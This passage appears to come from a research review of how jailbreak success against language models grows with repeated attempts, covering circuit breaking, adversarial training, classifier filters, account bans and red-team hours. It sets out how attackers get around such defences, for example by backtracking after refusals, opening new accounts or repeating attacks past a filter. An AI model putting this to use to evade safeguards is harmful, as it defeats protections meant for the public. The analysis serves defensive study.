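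They also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had only pre-training, with the instruction-tuned version, which was also trained to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. In the fitted law, tuning lowered the starting odds of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still led the model to follow the harmful pattern.

This interpretation depends on the Bayesian law being the right one, but other laws fit the data about as well. Across seven instruction-tuned models, its average fitting error was 16.3% of the mean probability, compared with 16.8% for a power law and 16.0% for a logistic curve. Most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

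### Independent attempts against a circuit-breaking model

For independent attempts, the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Hughes and colleagues, who tested Best-of-N on two Llama models. After 10,000 attempts, the success rate was 94% on the model without circuit breaking and 52% on the model with it. In an online discussion of the paper, someone who was apparently one of the researchers wrote that circuit breaking changed the exponent "a bit", and took this as some evidence that the defence does more than shift the level.

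A small difference in slope could come from how the researchers plotted the curves. They fitted the exponent to −log(ASR), not to the share of requests the model resists. At a success rate of 52%, −log(ASR) falls about 1.4 times as steeply as that share, while at 94% the two slopes are almost equal. If the resisted share fell with a slope of 0.30 for both models, the plotted slopes at those points would be 0.42 with circuit breaking and 0.31 without.

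The interpretation therefore depends on whether the plotted curve for the circuit-breaking model is steeper or flatter, which the reply does not specify. A slightly steeper curve would be consistent with no real change in slope. A flatter one would mean that the resisting share also fell more slowly, and by a larger margin than the plot suggests.

The undefended Llama is also a poor baseline. Its curve fell faster than any power law in the data that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed, but it levels off at large budgets in the plot by Hughes and colleagues. It levels off because of replies that human reviewers rejected, so the exponent depends on how the researchers handled a few false alarms. The paper also calls the undefended model Llama 3 in one place and Llama 3.1 in another. The circuit-breaking model is based on Llama 3, so the two models may differ in more than the defence.

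Better evidence comes from comparing which requests were hardest to jailbreak on each model. The circuit-breaking model's difficulty ranking correlated with those of the other models at only 0.3 to 0.5, compared with the usual 0.6 to 0.8. If circuit breaking had divided every request's per-attempt success rate by the same number, the ranking would not have changed, and the correlations should have stayed roughly the same.

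Hughes and colleagues single out only the circuit-breaking model as an exception, and their ranking method probably doesn't explain why. They ranked all unbroken requests as joint last, which discards information about nearly half of that model's requests, but half of the requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro also went unbroken.

Circuit breaking therefore probably protects some requests much more than others. This alone does not lower the slope at large budgets. The slope falls there only if the defence reduces the smallest success rates by the largest factors, and a change in how requests rank by difficulty does not show that it did.

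### A base model and its instruction-tuned version

Biroli measures the spread of difficulty across requests more directly. His analysis of noisy variations includes both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B. He describes each request by a barrier, the negative natural logarithm of its average success rate per attempt. The mean barrier was 0.72 for the base model and 4.40 for the tuned one, so the success rate for a typical request fell from 49% to 1.2%. The standard deviation of the barriers rose from 0.32 to 1.76.

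The next table shows how each change affects the average number of attempts needed for a first success, calculated from the fitted barriers. The middle column is for a hypothetical model with the tuned model's mean and the base model's spread.

| Request | Base model | Higher mean only | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 2 attempts | 81 | 81 |
| Harder than 84% of requests | 3 | 112 | 473 |
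| Harder than 98% of requests | 4 | 155 | 2,750 |

The higher mean multiplies the number of attempts needed by 40 in every row, which moves the whole curve to the right. The wider spread makes no difference for the typical request but adds more protection as requests get harder.

The effect on the slope follows from which requests remain. After N attempts, the requests that still resist are mostly those with barriers above ln N. If the spread is narrow, few requests lie far above the mean, and a modest increase in N breaks most of those that remain. If it is wide, many barriers are still higher. At large budgets, Biroli's formula for the slope is approximately:

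slope ≈ (ln N − mean barrier) / spread²

Doubling the spread therefore cuts the slope to a quarter, for a given distance between ln N and the mean barrier. Raising the mean also lowers the slope at any fixed N, but only because the attacker is at an earlier point on the same curve. Comparing slopes at a single budget would confuse the two effects. In the table, the change in shape appears as a multiplier that grows with difficulty, from 40 for the typical request to about 700 for the hardest.

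The drawback of a wide spread is that it leaves more requests that are much easier than average to jailbreak, so the model does worse against an attacker who makes only a few attempts. With the tuned model's spread, about one request in six has a success rate above 7%, whereas only 1.7% of requests would with the same mean and the base model's spread.

The fitted numbers suggest that tuning flattened the eventual curve. But there are several reasons not to credit safety training with all of the change:

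- **Instruction tuning teaches much more than refusal.** A base model continues text, and may respond to a harmful question with more questions or with something irrelevant. Tuning teaches it to answer, to stay on the subject and to refuse some requests. Any of these could change how success rates vary between requests. The Llama comparison by Arora and colleagues has the same problem.
- **The base model had little room for variation.** A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a barrier cannot fall below zero. With an average barrier of only 0.72, a spread of 1.76 would have been practically impossible. Almost any training that made compliance much rarer would have allowed the spread to grow.
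- **The attack was not necessarily the same.** Biroli set the strength of the noise separately for each model, and on a smaller Qwen model, doubling it had reduced the spread to a third.
- **Only one judge covered both versions.** Granite Guardian labelled the replies of both models. Biroli repeated the analysis with the stricter HarmBench classifier for the tuned Qwen models but not for the base model.

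By the same method, the spread in other tuned models was 0.55 for Qwen2.5 3B, 0.69 for Gemma 2 9B and 1.89 for Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction-tuned models evidently do not always have a wide spread, but the comparison does not include their base versions, so it cannot show how much tuning changed each one's spread. A cleaner test would fine-tune the same model twice, with and without the safety examples, and run the same attack on both versions.

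### How training can change the tail of hard cases

Theory gives some reason to expect that training can change the slope. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studied models that make repeated attempts at ordinary problems, using a simplified linear model that he could solve mathematically. In it, a case can be hard because its correct answer is inherently variable, or because the model has not yet learned enough to predict it well. These two causes produce two power laws, and the failure rate after k attempts is their sum:

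failure ≈ A × k^(−β) + B × k^(−γ)

The task fixes β, while training raises γ because a better-trained model makes smaller errors. At large k, the term that falls more slowly dominates, so the measured slope is the smaller of β and γ. More training data therefore raises the slope until γ reaches β. Further training still lowers the failure rate, but changes only the level.

Levi found the same rise and levelling-off in simulations, in an image-labelling task and in a small language model trained on between 10 and 6,309 solved school mathematics problems.

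In his experiments, success is what the developer wants, and training makes the curve steeper. To flatten the curve, safety training would have to create a tail of requests that almost never succeed. His model doesn't represent refusals, so it gives no reason to think that safety training does this. But his results do show that training can change the slope for a given set of problems.

The analogy may fit attackers better than defenders. An attacking model such as DialTree is trained to succeed, so more training might steepen its success curve as well as raise it. If so, a defender who measured the slope with an untrained attacker would underestimate how quickly a trained one's success grows with repeated attempts, but this remains a conjecture.

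### Computing effort on both sides

The largest study of attack effort before and after training, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), covers mostly classifiers, which are models that assign a label to a text. It used Pythia models with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters, along with several Qwen2.5 models. The tasks included recognising spam and deciding which of two assistant replies was less harmful. An attack succeeded if it made the model mislabel a text it had previously labelled correctly.

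Classifiers have an advantage for measuring curves. The correct label is known, so a judge's false alarms cannot accumulate as the attacker tries harder.

The defence was adversarial training in rounds. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. The attacks therefore adapted to the model as it improved, unlike the fixed conversations in most multi-turn datasets.

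Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and later rounds brought it below 5%. In one test on the spam task, a small amount of adversarial training lowered the success rate from 50% to under 10% for an attacker that used a millionth of the model's pre-training compute.

That comparison uses a single budget, so a change in either level or slope could explain the result. Howe and colleagues also found that, after training, success still rose smoothly with effort. They plot the success rate on a logit scale, log(ASR / (1 − ASR)), so their slopes can't be compared directly with those in either Best-of-N plot.

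The paper also measures how much more computation the attacker needs when the defender trains for longer. For the spam task, it plots the computation needed for a 2% attack success rate against the computation spent on adversarial training, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training doubles the computation the attacker needs. The slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, four times as much training would only double the computation the attacker needs.

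Unlike the slope of the success curve, this slope describes how quickly a defence improves with investment. It can be below 1 whether or not training flattens the success curve. It also compares rates of growth rather than total investment, so it doesn't reflect that a developer trains a model once, while an attacker using these methods has to repeat the search for each text.

Larger models needed fewer training examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. The attacker's advantage also shrank as models got larger. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more computation than defending it, though none of the models they tested had reached that point.

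Protection depended on how closely a new attack resembled the one used in training. All the attacks inserted a string of characters into the text. Training on strings at the end of the text also protected the larger models when the string came slightly earlier, but it did not reliably protect any model when the string came at the beginning. Further training also helped less against unfamiliar attacks.

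For this budget, the evidence indicates that adversarial training increases the resources an attack needs, but an attacker can overcome it by using more. Within the tested range, the extra resources the attacker needs grow more slowly than the defender's. The researchers applied adversarial training only to classifiers, so the experiments do not establish whether this also holds for models that write replies.

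### What carries over to conversations

A conversation can involve all three budgets. The target model's earlier replies accumulate in the conversation history a little like examples in a prompt, restarts give the attacker new attempts, and the attacking model uses computation to plan and reword its messages.

Multi-turn attacks resemble many-shot jailbreaking least in short conversations. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while many multi-turn attacks succeed within five turns, so those attacks must rely mostly on something else, such as the gradual change of subject. The many-shot results are more relevant to conversations with dozens of turns. The gap between the two training papers suggests that a developer who wants protection in long conversations should probably include some in the training data. The conversations in XGuard-Train average about five turns.

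Restarts fit the theory of independent attempts, so the circuit-breaking and Qwen comparisons are the closest evidence for them. But both used single prompts, and neither tested multi-turn safety training. A conversation also gives training another way to change the slope, because the model can refuse at several points.

In the earlier toy model, training halved the chance of acceptance at each of five steps, from 0.5 to 0.25. The table adds requests with fewer guarded messages (those the model might refuse). It compares an attacker who restarts the conversation after every refusal with one who deletes the refusal and retries until the model accepts the message.

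| Guarded messages | Conversations needed, restarting only | Calls needed for guarded messages, retrying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 → 4 | 2 → 4 |
| 3 | 8 → 64 | 6 → 12 |
| 5 | 32 → 1,024 | 10 → 20 |

When an attacker can only restart, the training squares each request's per-attempt success rate, which halves the slope if the benchmark has a power-law tail. When the attacker can backtrack and retry, the training doubles the number of calls each request takes and leaves the shape of the curve almost unchanged. The same training could therefore appear to change the slope in a test that allows only restarts, but only the level in a test that allows backtracking.

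## Limits on attempts in deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far let the attacker fail without consequences. A company that runs a chatbot can respond to failures by filtering each message and reply, tracking a user's earlier conversations, slowing the user down or closing the account. When it does, a success curve measured on the model alone overstates what an attacker could achieve on the service. The amount of overstatement depends mainly on how often failures lead to a block and how easily the attacker can come back.

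### What happens after a failed attempt

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes several layers of protection. The model may refuse a request. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biological, chemical or cyber risks, and passes any that do to a slower model, which can block the reply. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause a reply during a separate check for harm.

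OpenAI gives accounts that reach certain risk thresholds a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one. Repeated attempts at some kinds of prohibited work can count towards these thresholds. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, restrict it or ban it. The company also trained Astra to follow a stricter refusal policy, which OpenAI applies to accounts it considers higher risk. Failed attempts can therefore make the next one less likely to succeed, which does not happen when a researcher samples a model freely.

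A deployed system can send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on two of Anthropic's models, requests that trigger Fable 5's classifiers go to Opus 4.8, and the user can see the switch.

If the model complies with probability p and an output filter misses a share m of harmful replies, an attempt succeeds with probability p × m. A filter that misses one harmful reply in ten has the same effect as training that divides every p by 10. This assumes that the model and the filter fail independently, but a disguise that gets past one may also get past the other. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological topics separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

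A rate limit doesn't change how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of attempts, but it makes those attempts take longer. At 50 attempts a day, 1,000 attempts take 20 days, during which the company may notice the attack and fix the weakness.

### A simple model of blocking

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a permanent block with probability d. The chance S that the attacker ever succeeds follows in three steps:

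1. The first attempt succeeds with probability p.
2. It fails without a block with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), which leaves the attacker back at the start with the same chance S.
3. So S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × S, which gives

S = p / (p + d − pd)

If p is 0.1% and d is 1%, S is about 9%. With 1,000 unhindered attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%, and it would approach 100% with more attempts.

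When p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is small, the odds of succeeding before being blocked are roughly p to d, where d is the chance that an attempt leads to a block. Here those odds are one to ten, which gives the attacker about a 9% chance of ever succeeding. If training cuts p tenfold, that chance falls to about 1%, whereas an attacker who faces no limit can compensate by making more attempts.

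The effect is smaller across a benchmark because many requests are easy enough to succeed before a block. The next table uses the earlier Beta(0.4, 4) distribution and gives the attacker one account per request. "More requests with very small p" again means Beta(0.2, 4), which halves the slope.

| Attacker's limit | Before training | Every p divided by 10 | More requests with very small p |
|---|---|---|---|
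| 1,000 attempts, no blocking | 89% | 74% | 68% |
| 1% chance of a block after each failure | 65% | 33% | 43% |

If attackers can make 1,000 attempts without being blocked, the training that lowers the slope protects more requests. Once blocking is in place, the training that only changes the level does better, because few attackers make enough attempts for the slope to matter. A developer who can enforce a limit on attempts therefore has less reason to worry if training leaves the slope unchanged.

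The same formula applies to conversations. In the toy model with five guarded messages, training cut the chance of acceptance at each step from 0.5 to 0.25. Suppose each refusal has a 5% chance of closing the account. An attacker who restarts the conversation after every refusal would succeed 39% of the time before training and 2% after it. An attacker who deletes each refusal and retries that step would succeed 78% of the time before training and 50% after it. A limit based on refusals is therefore much weaker against the second attacker, who keeps the accepted steps and so gets fewer refusals before succeeding.

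The model holds d constant, but a real service may flag attempts more readily as failures accumulate, which would help the defender. Some attacks may also be harder to detect, and an attacker can learn to prefer them.

### New accounts

If d is 1%, an account lasts for 100 failed attempts on average. Ten accounts allow about 1,000 attempts and raise the chance of success from 9% to 61%. An attacker who can always open another account will still succeed eventually, and blocking only forces them to open a new one every hundred or so attempts.

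The limit works better if the service can recognise a returning attacker. Suppose that each time a blocked attacker tries to open a new account, the service has some chance of recognising them and shutting them out permanently. The same formula then gives the attacker's chance of ever succeeding, with the 9% chance per account in place of p and the chance of recognition in place of d. The attacker succeeds 17% of the time if the service recognises half of these attempts, and 50% of the time if it recognises only a tenth.

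Recognising users is harder when they reach a model through another company's app, because many people may share one business account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI also says that some API requests lack a persistent conversation identifier, so a different monitor, which looks for agents exceeding their users' instructions, cannot join them into a complete record.

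Well-resourced attackers may easily replace banned accounts. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls bans on individual accounts "almost useless" against foreign adversaries, in a discussion of Anthropic's restrictions on help with developing frontier models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* pairs protection of individual requests with investigations of coordinated campaigns to copy a model's abilities by collecting its outputs. The same combination would make sense against jailbreaks spread across many accounts.

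### The cost of false alarms

A service could make d very large by closing an account after any suspicious message, but it would also lock out many honest users. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are attackers, and each honest user sends 1,000 messages a year. If a false alarm closes an account once in every 100,000 honest messages, about 10,000 honest users lose their accounts each year. Even if the service catches every attacker, 99% of the accounts it closes belong to honest users, although a failed attack is a thousand times more likely than an honest message to trigger a closure.

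Waiting for three flags before closing an account would reduce the expected number of wrongful closures to less than one a year, if false alarms were independent. But it would also raise the attacker's chance of success on our example request from 9% to 25%. Many services would probably accept that trade-off.

But one user's false alarms are unlikely to be independent of each other. A security researcher or virologist may trigger the same classifier every week, so waiting for a third flag before acting would help them very little. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge has good and bad uses, and it offers verified researchers separate, more permissive access. With its earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also let users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

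Tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, give a rough measure of how often blocking individual requests affects honest users. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. A refused question harms an honest user much less than a closed account does, which is a good reason to respond to a single flag by blocking the reply and to close accounts only after a pattern of flags.

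### Results for the model and for the service

A deployed service may refuse harmful requests that its underlying model would answer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared several configurations of the same model, with and without OpenAI's classifiers. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused a set of requests for help with evading biological screening, but every version with full production safeguards refused throughout the testing. Testing only the finished service would not have revealed this problem. OpenAI corrected it in an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

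A deployed service can be harder to jailbreak than its underlying model because it adds safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology protections and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for approved organisations. For the preceding version, 5.1, Anthropic found that Mythos gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but performed about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn tests. Anthropic also reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable. Both findings can be true because Fable has more protection around the model.

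The table lists some of the published figures separately. The last row comes from *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), a news report on the re-release of the two models in July 2026.

| Test | What it measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreak prompts, cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra, model alone | 91.5% refused (GPT-5.6 Sol: 59%) | OpenAI |
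| Fixed jailbreak prompts, high-risk biology | GPT-6 Astra, model alone | 97.3% refused (GPT-5.6 Sol: 5.8%) | OpenAI |
| Biology requests a model should refuse | GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | 82.9% refused (GPT-5.6 Sol: 66.2%) | OpenAI |
| One known jailbreak technique | Fable 5's new classifier | over 99% blocked | Poireault |

SecureBio used different requests and its own scoring, so the third row does not mean that safeguards made Astra less safe. The first two rows probably overstate the improvement, because OpenAI had instructed the attacking models to write prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which is some evidence that the protection generalises.

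None of the four results shows how success grows with repeated attempts, and a 99% block rate is compatible with very different levels of protection. If Fable 5's classifier misses 1% of attacks that use this technique, and the misses are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. If it always misses the same 1%, repeating a blocked attack doesn't help. If the misses are independent but each blocked try carries a 10% chance of losing the account, the attacker's chance drops to 9%.

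OpenAI did measure repeated attempts on Astra in another test, again without its production safeguards. Attacking models held multi-turn conversations with Astra and adapted their strategy to its replies. For a budget of n attempts, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them, so the pass rate is 1 − ASR@n. OpenAI plots this rate against the budget and reports that Astra improved on earlier models, even though the attackers were quite different from those used in its training.

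Such a curve could show a change in slope, but safety training might not be the cause, because Astra differs from its predecessors in many other ways. Gains like these can also reverse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the next models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance".

The Astra system card also reports results for indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The estimated rate of attack success within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates should not be plotted on a jailbreak curve, because the attacker is not the user. The attacker may have no account on the service, and closing the user's account would punish the victim.

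### Hours needed to find a jailbreak

Public institutes often report how long skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes the best-known figures. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. This is probably the same result as the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours in Davies's talk, a factor of 42.

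The averages hide large differences between topics. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributed the gap to developers concentrating on a small set of misuse requests. A jailbreak time measured for one kind of harm is therefore a poor guide to the others.

Later results are of the same order. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes what may be the same attack, which worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn settings where the model acted as an agent.

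Anthropic says that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries came at a constant rate, this would suggest an average of at least 330 hours per discovery, at 95% confidence. But testers differ in skill, and a narrower jailbreak can still matter. One technique prompted US export controls, and Anthropic responded with the classifier in the last row of the table. People can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. When a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its launch, Anthropic replied that the result was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

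To convert testers' hours into attempts, we would need to know how quickly they worked and how much they automated. The Star describes a case in which UK AISI's algorithm sent thousands of prompts before it jailbroke one system. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert time may become a less useful measure of difficulty.

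These tests may also leave out the blocking that an ordinary attacker would face. The private firms that tested Astra could see which stage of the safeguards had stopped them, and OpenAI has built custom configurations for AISI's tests. An outsider would get less feedback and could lose accounts along the way, so finding a jailbreak might take considerably longer. But once someone has found a universal jailbreak, it works on many requests, and later users may trigger few refusals for the provider to notice.

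A developer can also fix a deployed service after someone finds a jailbreak, which a fixed success curve does not account for. AISI found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring systems, and OpenAI used them to strengthen those systems. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot fix those copies or stop their use by closing an account. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.
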